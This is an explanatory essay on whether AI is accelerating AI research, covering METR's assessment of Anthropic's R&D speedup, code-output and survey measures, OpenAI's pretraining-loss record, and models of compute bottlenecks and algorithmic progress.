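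Bostrom argues that intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort applied, weighted by its quality, divided by how strongly the problem resists that effort. Thorstad accepts several of Bostrom's reasons for expecting low resistance, such as the gains from training a system on a much larger library. But he replies that these are ordinary improvements that would soon run out, and that they give no reason to think resistance would stay low for long.

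Thorstad makes a similar criticism of Chalmers, who defended the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. Chalmers argued that a fairly small difference in ability allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer, so the example may reflect a particular talent more than intelligence.

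Estimates of *r* are considerably better than the Turing example because they draw on decades of data from several fields. But they too describe only the part of the curve already observed, and an explosion would take AI far beyond it. Ord argues from the mathematics that, without strong assumptions about the shape of the whole curve, measurements over a limited stretch can neither confirm nor rule out runaway growth. He suggests also tracking how the returns change over time and how short the rounds can become, and proposes that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

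## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

By October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had a year earlier, and AI was probably responsible for most of the difference. This estimate comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, whose staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. By the company's own figures, its engineers produce many times as much code as they used to, and in informal polls staff have said that AI makes them about 12 times as fast. These higher figures don't contradict METR's estimate, because a company can write far more code without its models improving nearly as fast.

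### Lines of code

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company was adding to its codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding tool, Claude Code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In its October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that this had risen to over 45 times the 2024 level in the third quarter and that Claude wrote over 90% of the code in September.

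The amount of code written is a poor measure of research progress. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. AI often uses more lines than a person would for the same job, and it makes it easy to write code that nobody would have bothered to write before. In April 2026, for instance, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors to a thousandth of its former level. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic says it wouldn't have been done otherwise, so the estimate doesn't measure time saved.

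The later figure calls for even more caution. If code output were a measure of research speed, Anthropic's research would have become more than five times as fast between spring and summer 2026, and no other evidence suggests a speedup close to that size.

### Self-reports

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much they produced with its Mythos Preview model, compared with what they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should leave out work like the 800 fixes, but Anthropic still thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports higher estimates by October, when staff voted with emoji in informal Slack polls and on average put the gain from the best internal model at about 12 times. METR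 treated those polls as very loose evidence.

People can misjudge whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced open-source developers used AI tools on some tasks, chosen at random, and not on others. They took about 20% longer with AI, yet believed it had made them about 20% faster.

That trial used tools that are long out of date, and METR hasn't been able to repeat it properly. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that more and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The developers who gain most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the new experiment probably underestimates the speed-up. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. The old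 result is no evidence that AI slows developers down today, but it is still a good reason to distrust their impressions of how much it helps.

Poor surveys can also make AI look less useful than it is. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the danger from automated research was very low, based partly on a staff survey. METR (2026) replied that the survey was weak evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and people rarely give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but based on other evidence.

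### From faster coding to faster research

Even a perfect measure of coding speed would overstate the effect on research, since researchers also read, plan and wait for experiments. Computer engineers have a formula for this, called Amdahl's law:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of the original time spent on the part AI speeds up, and *s* is how many times as fast that part becomes. If half the work goes eight times as fast, the job takes 0.5 + 0.0625 = 0.5625 of its original time, so it gets done about 1.8 times as fast. Even if that half took no time, the job would get done only twice as fast.

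Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, found that Amdahl's law doesn't fit Anthropic's eightfold figure. The law assumes that every project needs the same amount of code and the same amount of other work. Under that assumption, someone who used to spend half the day coding could at most double the amount of code they write, but Anthropic's engineers wrote eight times as much. Either they are using extra code in place of other work, for example by running a quick test instead of thinking a question through, or much of the extra code is worth less than the old code.

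Kwa began with the first possibility. In the simplest version of his model, a researcher's output is the square root of the amount of code multiplied by the square root of the amount of other work. With eight times the code and the same amount of other work, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. This result hardly depends on how well code can replace other work. Output is 2.7 times as high if code is a fairly poor substitute and 2.9 times as high if it is a fairly good one. The coding speedup needed to explain the eightfold figure varies more, from about 23 times in the first case to about five times in the second.

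The quality of the code matters much more. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the margin of error was wide. If the same is true at Anthropic, adjusting for those extra lines reduces the increase in code to 4.4-fold and the increase in output to 2.1-fold. If half of the remaining code does little for research, output is 1.5 times as high. Kwa settled on a central estimate of about 2.5, and some of his colleagues thought he was reading too much into a single measure.

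A researcher's output still isn't the pace of research, because new ideas need computing power to test them. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has suggested a rough formula:

pace of software progress = labour^0.55 × computing power for research^0.45

If computing power stays the same, 2.8 times as much labour makes progress about 1.8 times as fast. So even if all the new code were as good as the old, an eightfold increase in code would not quite double the pace of progress.

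In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of its research in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If Claude's share took no human time and Claude gave no help with the rest, research would be only 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. But the share has grown quickly. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. His projection assumes that the remaining tasks will be no harder to hand over to Claude than the first quarter were.

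### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment is stronger evidence because it measures how good the finished models are rather than how busy the researchers were. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which it mostly used for data analysis. The team didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself.

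They asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and, if so, how much of the change was due to AI. To answer the first question, they used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined score described earlier. They compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. The data included models that Anthropic never released, which METR could date by when most employees gained access to them.

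| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Alternative methods | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it allows for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of which models to include. The result also depends on METR's assumption about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed, and most alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

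METR has two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than other developers do. Only the first explanation would be a reason to lower the main estimate.

METR's overall judgement of about 2 also draws on interviews and evidence it can't publish, and not everyone on the team agreed with it. It applies to well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. Scores on many tests of such tasks are close to the maximum, and progress on messier work may be slower.

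METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. If the pace had doubled, for example, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause, but it thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

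Anthropic had the right to remove anything confidential, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Its stated reason, quoted by METR, was to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. Outsiders can therefore examine the index scores but have to trust METR on the rest, including nearly all the support for the 80% figure. METR says its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

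The review also showed that Anthropic's public and private accounts differed. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less definite in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

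The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial given a plausible range of 1.3 to 3, but it mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets its threshold at a doubling. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

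### OpenAI's pretraining record

OpenAI has published a different kind of measurement. Before a language model learns to answer questions, it goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in enormous amounts of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen:

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69. At 60%, the loss would be 0.51.

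In November 2026, OpenAI released the losses of 13 models trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits the data with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the probability a typical model gives to the right token used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

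A sevenfold change is much larger than anything in METR's Anthropic data, but a given change in loss does not correspond to a fixed change in ability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code for users. He still considers loss an excellent research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

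Two broader indices of AI ability show no matching break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's researchers hypothesized on 5 December that models differ in how much they gain from writing out longer reasoning. If so, a model's score depends on this gain as well as on how well it predicts text, so scores and text prediction needn't improve together.

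There is also a simpler explanation for the break, which doesn't involve AI doing research. The pseudonymous writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, recalls that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale pretraining. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have made further quick gains by training bigger models with computing power it already had.

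The timing fits well, but the size of the change is harder to explain. Two years of progress at the old rate would lower the loss by only 0.044, which now takes less than four months. If OpenAI's pretraining really was stuck, though, the old rate was unusually low, and a backlog of ideas could lower the loss by much more than that. The record will remain weak evidence that AI is speeding up research unless OpenAI's loss keeps falling at the new rate for another year or so.

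### Was AI really the cause at Anthropic?

Two objections to METR's 80% accept that Anthropic has sped up but credit more of the change to something else.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes much of the speedup to the computing power that researchers use for experiments. METR ruled out growth in training computation, which is a different quantity. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, the company has a strong reason to give them more chips. Suppose labour and computing power for research both double. In Greenblatt's formula, progress also doubles, with labour contributing a factor of 1.46 and computing power a factor of 1.37. Going by the exponents, labour accounts for 55% of the gain. Applying that share to METR's 80% attributes 44% to AI, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that the true share is below half.

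Anthropic might have bought those chips because AI made its researchers more productive, so whether to credit the gain from them to AI is partly a matter of definition. The distinction matters for self-reinforcement because a software loop running on a fixed stock of chips couldn't include that gain.

The other objection comes from the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun that year and still running. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, which learn by reinforcement to work through problems step by step. The pace was roughly steady both before and after that speedup. Anthropic's models show the same pattern about a year later. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speedup, because agents weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's speedup may have come later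 because it adopted large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

This is a serious alternative, and it partly agrees with METR, which also thinks factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. The disagreement is over why progress was still fast a year later. METR says AI had become the main reason by October 2026, but the evidence that would settle the question is redacted.

### A one-off gain or a compounding one?

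A speed-up can be large without feeding on itself. A new tool might double the pace of research once and leave it there.

Suppose AI now improves at twice its old pace (the figures here are invented). The pace might stay there, double again after every two years' worth of progress, or fall to 1.5 times the old pace after a year and 1.25 times after 18 months. The table gives the total progress in each case, measured in years' worth at the old pace.

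| | After 12 months | After 18 months | After 21 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace stays doubled | 2 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Gains compound | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Gains fade | 2 | 2.75 | 3.1 |

The three cases are identical for the first year, and METR has only about a year of data since the change. Its main analysis also gives a single average pace for that year, so it can't show whether the pace rose during the year.

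The data count against a single jump followed by a return to the old pace. Mowshowitz notes that from public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made one leap with Mythos Preview and otherwise improved at its old rate. Unreleased models rule that out. Adding the newest of them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9, whereas after a single leap, later models should have lowered it. There may still have been both a leap and a lasting speed-up. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a leap at Mythos followed by 1.63 times the earlier pace also fits well.

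The clearest sign of compounding would be AI research that repeatedly speeds up while its staff and computing power grow no faster than before. Each speedup should come some months after researchers get a better model, since they need time to use it to build a successor. A new training method would instead speed up each company once, when it adopted the method, and the company's pace would then hold steady.

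Even maintaining a steady pace may require some feedback, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. If human staff numbers grow as they always have, AI has to contribute more every year just to keep progress at twice its old rate. A flat line on the graph could therefore mean that feedback exists but is only strong enough to offset the growing difficulty of research.

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) breaks the loop into three links. Better models supply more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Davidson thinks METR's findings show that the first link is much stronger than he had believed, because two years of progress on the index brought a surprisingly large increase in labour. He revised his views on the other two only slightly. Progress at Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training computation,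 which counts against the most extreme view of bottlenecks, that extra labour is nearly useless without more chips. But a bottleneck that limits progress only at several times today's pace would not have shown up yet. Davidson had earlier put the chance that progress would initially accelerate after full automation at about 60%. He now considers this more likely than before but says it could still go either way.

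### Cotra's extrapolation

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, drew a much more dramatic conclusion from it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by far more than that. Her reasoning has three steps:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training computation, and the growth of computation hasn't sped up. If each used to supply half of all progress, algorithms must now improve three times as fast to double the total, since ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2. If algorithms supplied two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
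2. Better algorithms come from research labour and from experiments. If both matter equally, the pace rises with the square root of labour, so labour must have grown by the square of 2 to 3, which is 4 to 9 times.
3. After months of faster progress, the easy ideas are scarcer. Keeping up the pace now takes even more labour, perhaps 10 times as much as without AI.

Cotra's figure of 10 times means that it is as if researchers lived through ten days for every day that passes outside, not that each researcher now leads a team of ten. The square root in her second step has some independent support, because in the Forethought model described earlier, researchers who think 30 times as fast speed up software progress about 5.5 times, which is the square root of 30. Her result is also close to the 12 times from the Slack polls, but people judge their own speed so badly that this agreement is weak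 evidence.

Cotra then supposes that the gains compound. She says a naive extrapolation of this trend reaches superintelligence within a year, by about November 2027. That is much sooner than most outside researchers had forecast. Many of them had underestimated AI's effect on research before, and Mowshowitz recalls that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

The estimate of 10 times depends heavily on the starting figure. If progress is 1.3 times as fast as before, and algorithms and computation matter equally, Cotra's first two steps give researchers a speed-up of 2.6 times. If progress is three times as fast, they give 25 times. METR would find neither starting figure surprising, so its data allow a tenfold range for the quantity Cotra wants to extrapolate. If Tadepalli is right that AI supplied only about half of the extra progress, AI alone would have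 made progress 1.5 times as fast, and the same two steps give a speed-up of 4 times.

The date depends even more on how much each further improvement speeds up research. Suppose the pace doubles with every year's worth of progress, measured at the old rate. Starting from today's doubled pace, the next year's worth takes six months, the one after that takes three months and the third takes six weeks, so an enormous amount of progress fits into a single year. If the pace doubles only with every two years' worth, the first two years' worth takes twelve months, the next two take six months and the two after that take three. METR's published data can't distinguish between these cases.

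Delays would lengthen either series. Training a leading model takes about three months, longer than the whole six-week stage, so engineers would have to make training much faster or find most of their improvements without retraining. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), though Anthropic redacted the analysis of specific bottlenecks.

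AI could also speed up only some of the work. According to Chan and Huamani, METR doesn't believe that AI can yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". If choosing what to study stays a human job, the time it takes will limit the overall speed-up however fast everything else becomes, as Amdahl's law describes. Cotra's second step also assumes that extra labour can keep making up for a shortage of experiments. If it can't, making researchers another ten times as fast will add much less to progress than the square root implies.

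## Would computing power and physical experiments cap the loop?

A million AI researchers working for one company would still have to test their ideas on the company's chips. If the number of chips stays fixed, adding researchers leaves each with a smaller share and may only make them wait longer to run experiments. This is the main objection to a software intelligence explosion, meaning one driven by better software alone. Growth models often leave out this limit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, for instance, covers only how well AI labour replaces human labour.

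Cunningham and colleagues distinguish three uses of chips in AI research: training new models, running experiments and running the AIs that do the research. A shortage of chips for any of these could slow the loop, but most of the debate is about experiments.

Suppose a company devotes enough chips to experiments to perform 10²⁵ operations a day, about as many as OpenAI used to run its models in 2025. A million AI researchers would then get 10¹⁹ operations each per day. Training GPT-2 took roughly 2 × 10²¹ operations in 2019, and Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms have since cut the number needed to match it by a factor of about 700. Each researcher could therefore train about three models as good as GPT-2 every day. But a single run of 10²⁶ operations, closer to the scale of a leading model, would occupy all the chips for ten days, so the million researchers would share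 about 36 of these runs a year. How severe their chip shortage is depends on how much they can learn from small models.

### When labour grows and chips don't

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how well one input can replace another. If labour and computing power have equal weight and both start at 1, the standard formula is

research output = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

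When σ is exactly 1, this becomes the square root of compute times labour. The table shows research output when labour grows and compute stays at 1.

| σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000 | Labour × 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 88 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | about 250,000 |

If σ is 0.5, a thousandfold increase in labour nearly doubles output, and no amount of labour can more than double it. Any σ below 1 implies a ceiling, but the ceiling can be very high. If σ is 0.9, the ceiling is 512 times the starting output, and even a millionfold increase in labour leaves output far below that ceiling. So showing that σ is below 1 isn't enough to show that progress would soon stop.

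Experience so far does little to settle which of the four cases is right. AI has probably not yet sped up researchers by much more than a factor of ten, and with ten times as much labour (the first column), the cases differ by a factor of less than two and a half.

The elasticity also changes how strong the feedback must be. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out the conditions for explosive growth when AI can do all the research and the number of chips is fixed. In the notation used earlier, they are:

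- If σ is above 1, *r* must exceed 1, as in the standard model.
- If σ is 1 and the two inputs have equal weight, *r* must exceed 2, because only half of the research input grows.
- If σ is below 1, ideas must get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, since human researchers alone could then produce an explosion.

Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2 for *r* already includes a deduction for fixed experimental computing power, so comparing it with the stricter threshold of 2 would count that limit twice. The conditions also concern growth that accelerates indefinitely. With σ at 0.9, research could still become 17 times as productive before the ceiling mattered much, which would be a large change even if it later faded.

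### Evidence from four companies

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure σ. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and looked at how each company's mix of staff and computing power changed as wages changed relative to the price of computing. If that ratio doubles and a company responds by using four times as much computing per employee, σ is 2, and if the company doesn't change the mix, σ is 0.

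They did this in two ways, first by counting raw computing power and then by counting how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. By the second measure, if a company's computing power and the size of its models both grow tenfold, it can run no more experiments than before.

| Data used | σ for raw computing power | σ for near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
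| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| All, with compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, though the model doesn't allow a negative elasticity. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The other version implies that labour can easily replace computing power. Both estimates use the same history. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages and companies moved their spending towards it, which suggests that labour and computing are substitutes. But models grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent relatively more on experiments, so they may have been unable to do without them.

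Whitfill and Wu describe their checks as giving similar results throughout. That is true of the experiments version, but the 0.89 in the last row is below the threshold of 1, while 2.58 is above it. The margin of error for 0.89 also includes 1, so even the optimistic version doesn't firmly rule out a bottleneck.

The worst problem is that Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing. *The Information* had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. It also puts effectively the same series on both sides of the second regression, so the nearly perfect fit is no reason to trust it.

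The headcounts also include sales and operations staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Better figures may become available. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how the company divides its computing power, and Cunningham and colleagues have asked all AI companies to publish what they spend on each research input. But even perfect records would come from companies whose labour and chips grew together, so they wouldn't directly show what happens when a company has a thousand times as much research labour on the same chips.

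In the meantime, many forecasters choose something in between. Greenblatt's formula has an elasticity of 1 and gives labour slightly more weight than computing power. A thousand times as much labour would then make software progress 45 times as fast. If AIs did all the research, a company would make the fastest progress by using 55% of its chips to run them and 45% to run experiments.

### Getting more from each experiment

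The simplest reply to the objection is that researchers can run smaller experiments. Whitfill and Wu represent this in their model with a number *x*, which is 1,000 if an experiment a thousandth of full size is enough to predict the full-size result. The company with 36 large runs a year could then do about 36,000 useful experiments instead. With a million researchers, that would still be only one experiment a year for every 28 of them, and the gain happens only once if *x* stays fixed. AI has to keep getting better at predicting large results from small experiments to keep relieving the bottleneck.

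AI researchers could also choose their experiments more carefully. If one idea in ten works today, a team that could always identify the working ideas in advance would get ten times as many successes from the same chips. That is the most it could gain by avoiding failures, though it might also find ideas with bigger benefits. Choosing experiments takes computing power too, so at some point running an experiment takes less than working out whether to run it.

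Another reply is that better algorithms reduce the computation each experiment needs. If a company learns to train the same model with a tenth of the computation, it can run ten times as many tests of that model. But it will probably want to use the same discovery to build a better model, and tests close to the new frontier will need as many chips as tests close to the old one did. Whitfill and Wu therefore leave efficiency gains out of their count of near-frontier experiments, because such gains increase the effective computing power for research and for training by the same proportion. The reply works if a company is willing to keep studying models of a fixed ability. That may be enough to find faster code, but not to discover what a much more capable system can do.

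*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much computation went into developing each of 36 innovations used in training Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among the innovations that took significant resources, the computation required doubled every year. If that continued, a company with a fixed stock of chips could develop only half as many of them each year as the year before. But some innovations took little computation, and Barnett concludes that limits on computing power alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

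### Improvements that only pay off at scale

Small experiments are a poor substitute for large ones if the best ideas barely help small models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found signs that the most important ideas so far have barely helped small models. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of those gains, Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more computation it then needed.

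Most of the tested changes each made training less than twice as efficient. Together, they made training 7.9 times as efficient as it was with an LSTM, the leading type of language model before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements overlap. Including other researchers' estimates for changes the experiments didn't cover brought the total to about 76, but 22,000 is nearly 300 times that.

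They then trained models of different sizes and found that the gap between LSTMs and transformers, the design behind today's language models, widens with scale. A transformer needed about an eighth of the computation to reach an easy target and about a 29th to reach a harder one. Extending the curves to the largest typical training runs of 2023 gave this breakdown:

- Replacing LSTMs with early transformers made training 352 times as efficient.
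- Better rules for dividing computation between a bigger model and more data, known as Chinchilla scaling, gave another factor of 3.7.
- Everything else they considered gave a factor of about 2.6.

The product is roughly 3,360, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the doublings in it. On this account, much of what looks like steady progress in algorithms came from running a few good ideas on ever more chips. A company with a fixed number of chips would lose that part of the progress. It might also fail to recognise the next such idea, because at small scale the idea would look like a minor improvement or a step backwards.

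The measured rate of algorithmic progress can also depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. As these models get bigger, their efficiency advantage over LSTMs rises by about 63% a year, but their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two, so measured against the transformer the annual rate of progress is zero.

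This is a strong reason not to treat algorithmic progress as independent of chips, but the exact breakdown is uncertain. The largest model in the scaling experiments had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), so a small error in the slope of either curve becomes a large one when extrapolated to 2023 scale. Genewein and colleagues attribute the gains mostly to many small changes. The 700-fold saving since GPT-2 also suggests that progress at modest scale has been faster than Gundlach and colleagues found. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the switch from LSTMs can't explain any of that saving. Better training data may explain some of it, and Epoch AI notes that the term "algorithmic progress" usually covers better data too.

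Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the objection but thinks it is small in practice. His reason is that AI companies probably compare each model with the last one, not with a design from a decade earlier, so the growth in computing power between the two is modest. He illustrates this with invented figures:

1. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026.
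2. Its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model, so the new algorithms look about three times as efficient.
3. For a fixed stock of chips, the company should instead test the 2026 algorithms at the 2025 scale of 10²⁵ operations. Suppose the old algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match that result. The gain is then 2.5 times.

*r* depends on the number of doublings, and a 2.5-fold increase contains about a sixth fewer doublings than a 3-fold increase, so an *r* of 1.2 would fall to about 1.0. Davidson is probably right that the correction is modest, but with estimates this close to the threshold, even a modest correction could decide whether progress accelerates. Davidson and Houlden had already lowered their estimate because some past discoveries needed bigger computers, so their 1.2 already includes part of this correction. AI companies could measure the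 rest by retraining smaller models with their newest methods, and Davidson asks them to publish the results.

### Anthropic's account of its own progress

In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had driven most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which was less than outsiders had usually guessed.

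Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* gives examples from Kaplan's data. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than the company's reasoning model o3, but scored 137 against o3's 149. The differences in score came from reinforcement learning. Companies test their models differently, so Anthropic's and OpenAI's scores are only roughly comparable, but the examples show that a company can improve its models a good deal without a bigger pretraining run.

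Another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said that as AI takes over more research on algorithms, progress might keep accelerating even if training runs don't grow much, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

The word "most" allows exceptions. In the discussion thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), commenter Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in appearing efficient, though publishing the figures helps its competitors.

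Even if Kaplan's account is correct, it answers only part of the objection. It weakens the claim that progress needs ever larger training runs, but a figure for the finished run leaves out the experiments that led to it. Kaplan himself calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If leading models need so little computation, experiments may now use more chips than final training runs do, the reverse of the ratio that Whitfill and Wu assumed. Kaplan's account is also compatible with Tadepalli's view that more computing power for experiments explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. Better algorithms may have produced most of the gains, but a growing supply of chips may have helped researchers find them.

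### How long a training run takes

Training time can limit the loop even when there are enough chips. If every improvement requires a new model and training takes three months, the loop can run at most four times a year, however fast the AI researchers work.

Three-month training runs limit the loop to four rounds a year, but they don't limit how much each round improves efficiency. If each round made training three times as efficient, training would become 81 times as efficient in a year, compared with three to six times at the recent pace. Progress could therefore be far faster than today's, though without doublings every few days.

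The three-month training time is also partly a choice, since companies train for as long as it takes to get the best model from their chips before a competitor overtakes them. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take ten days at 10²⁵ operations a day, if the chips worked as efficiently on training as on serving customers. More efficient methods could shorten runs further, but training can't become instantaneous, because each step starts from the result of the last and adding chips eventually stops making the steps faster.

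Many improvements don't need a full training run. The gains from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet, for example, came without a noticeable improvement in pretraining. Training time therefore slows the loop without stopping it, though it does rule out infinite growth, as in Ord's theorem. It matters most when the next advance needs a new and much larger model, because that round can't finish until the model is trained.

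### Factories, electricity and money

A software loop can run on a fixed stock of chips without new factories, but a company can also add chips. How fast it can add them determines how long a shortage of experiments would last.

Buying chips from others is the quickest way to get more computing power, but it has a limit. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Acquiring all the rest would give it only seven to ten times as much. With the weight and elasticity in Greenblatt's formula, ten times as much research computing would make software progress a little under three times as fast, which is a large gain but one the company could make only once.

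Making more chips also takes time. New factories take years to build, and even in an existing one, a wafer of advanced chips takes around three months to go through hundreds of steps. If the software loop lasts a year, few of the chips that result from it will be ready before it ends.

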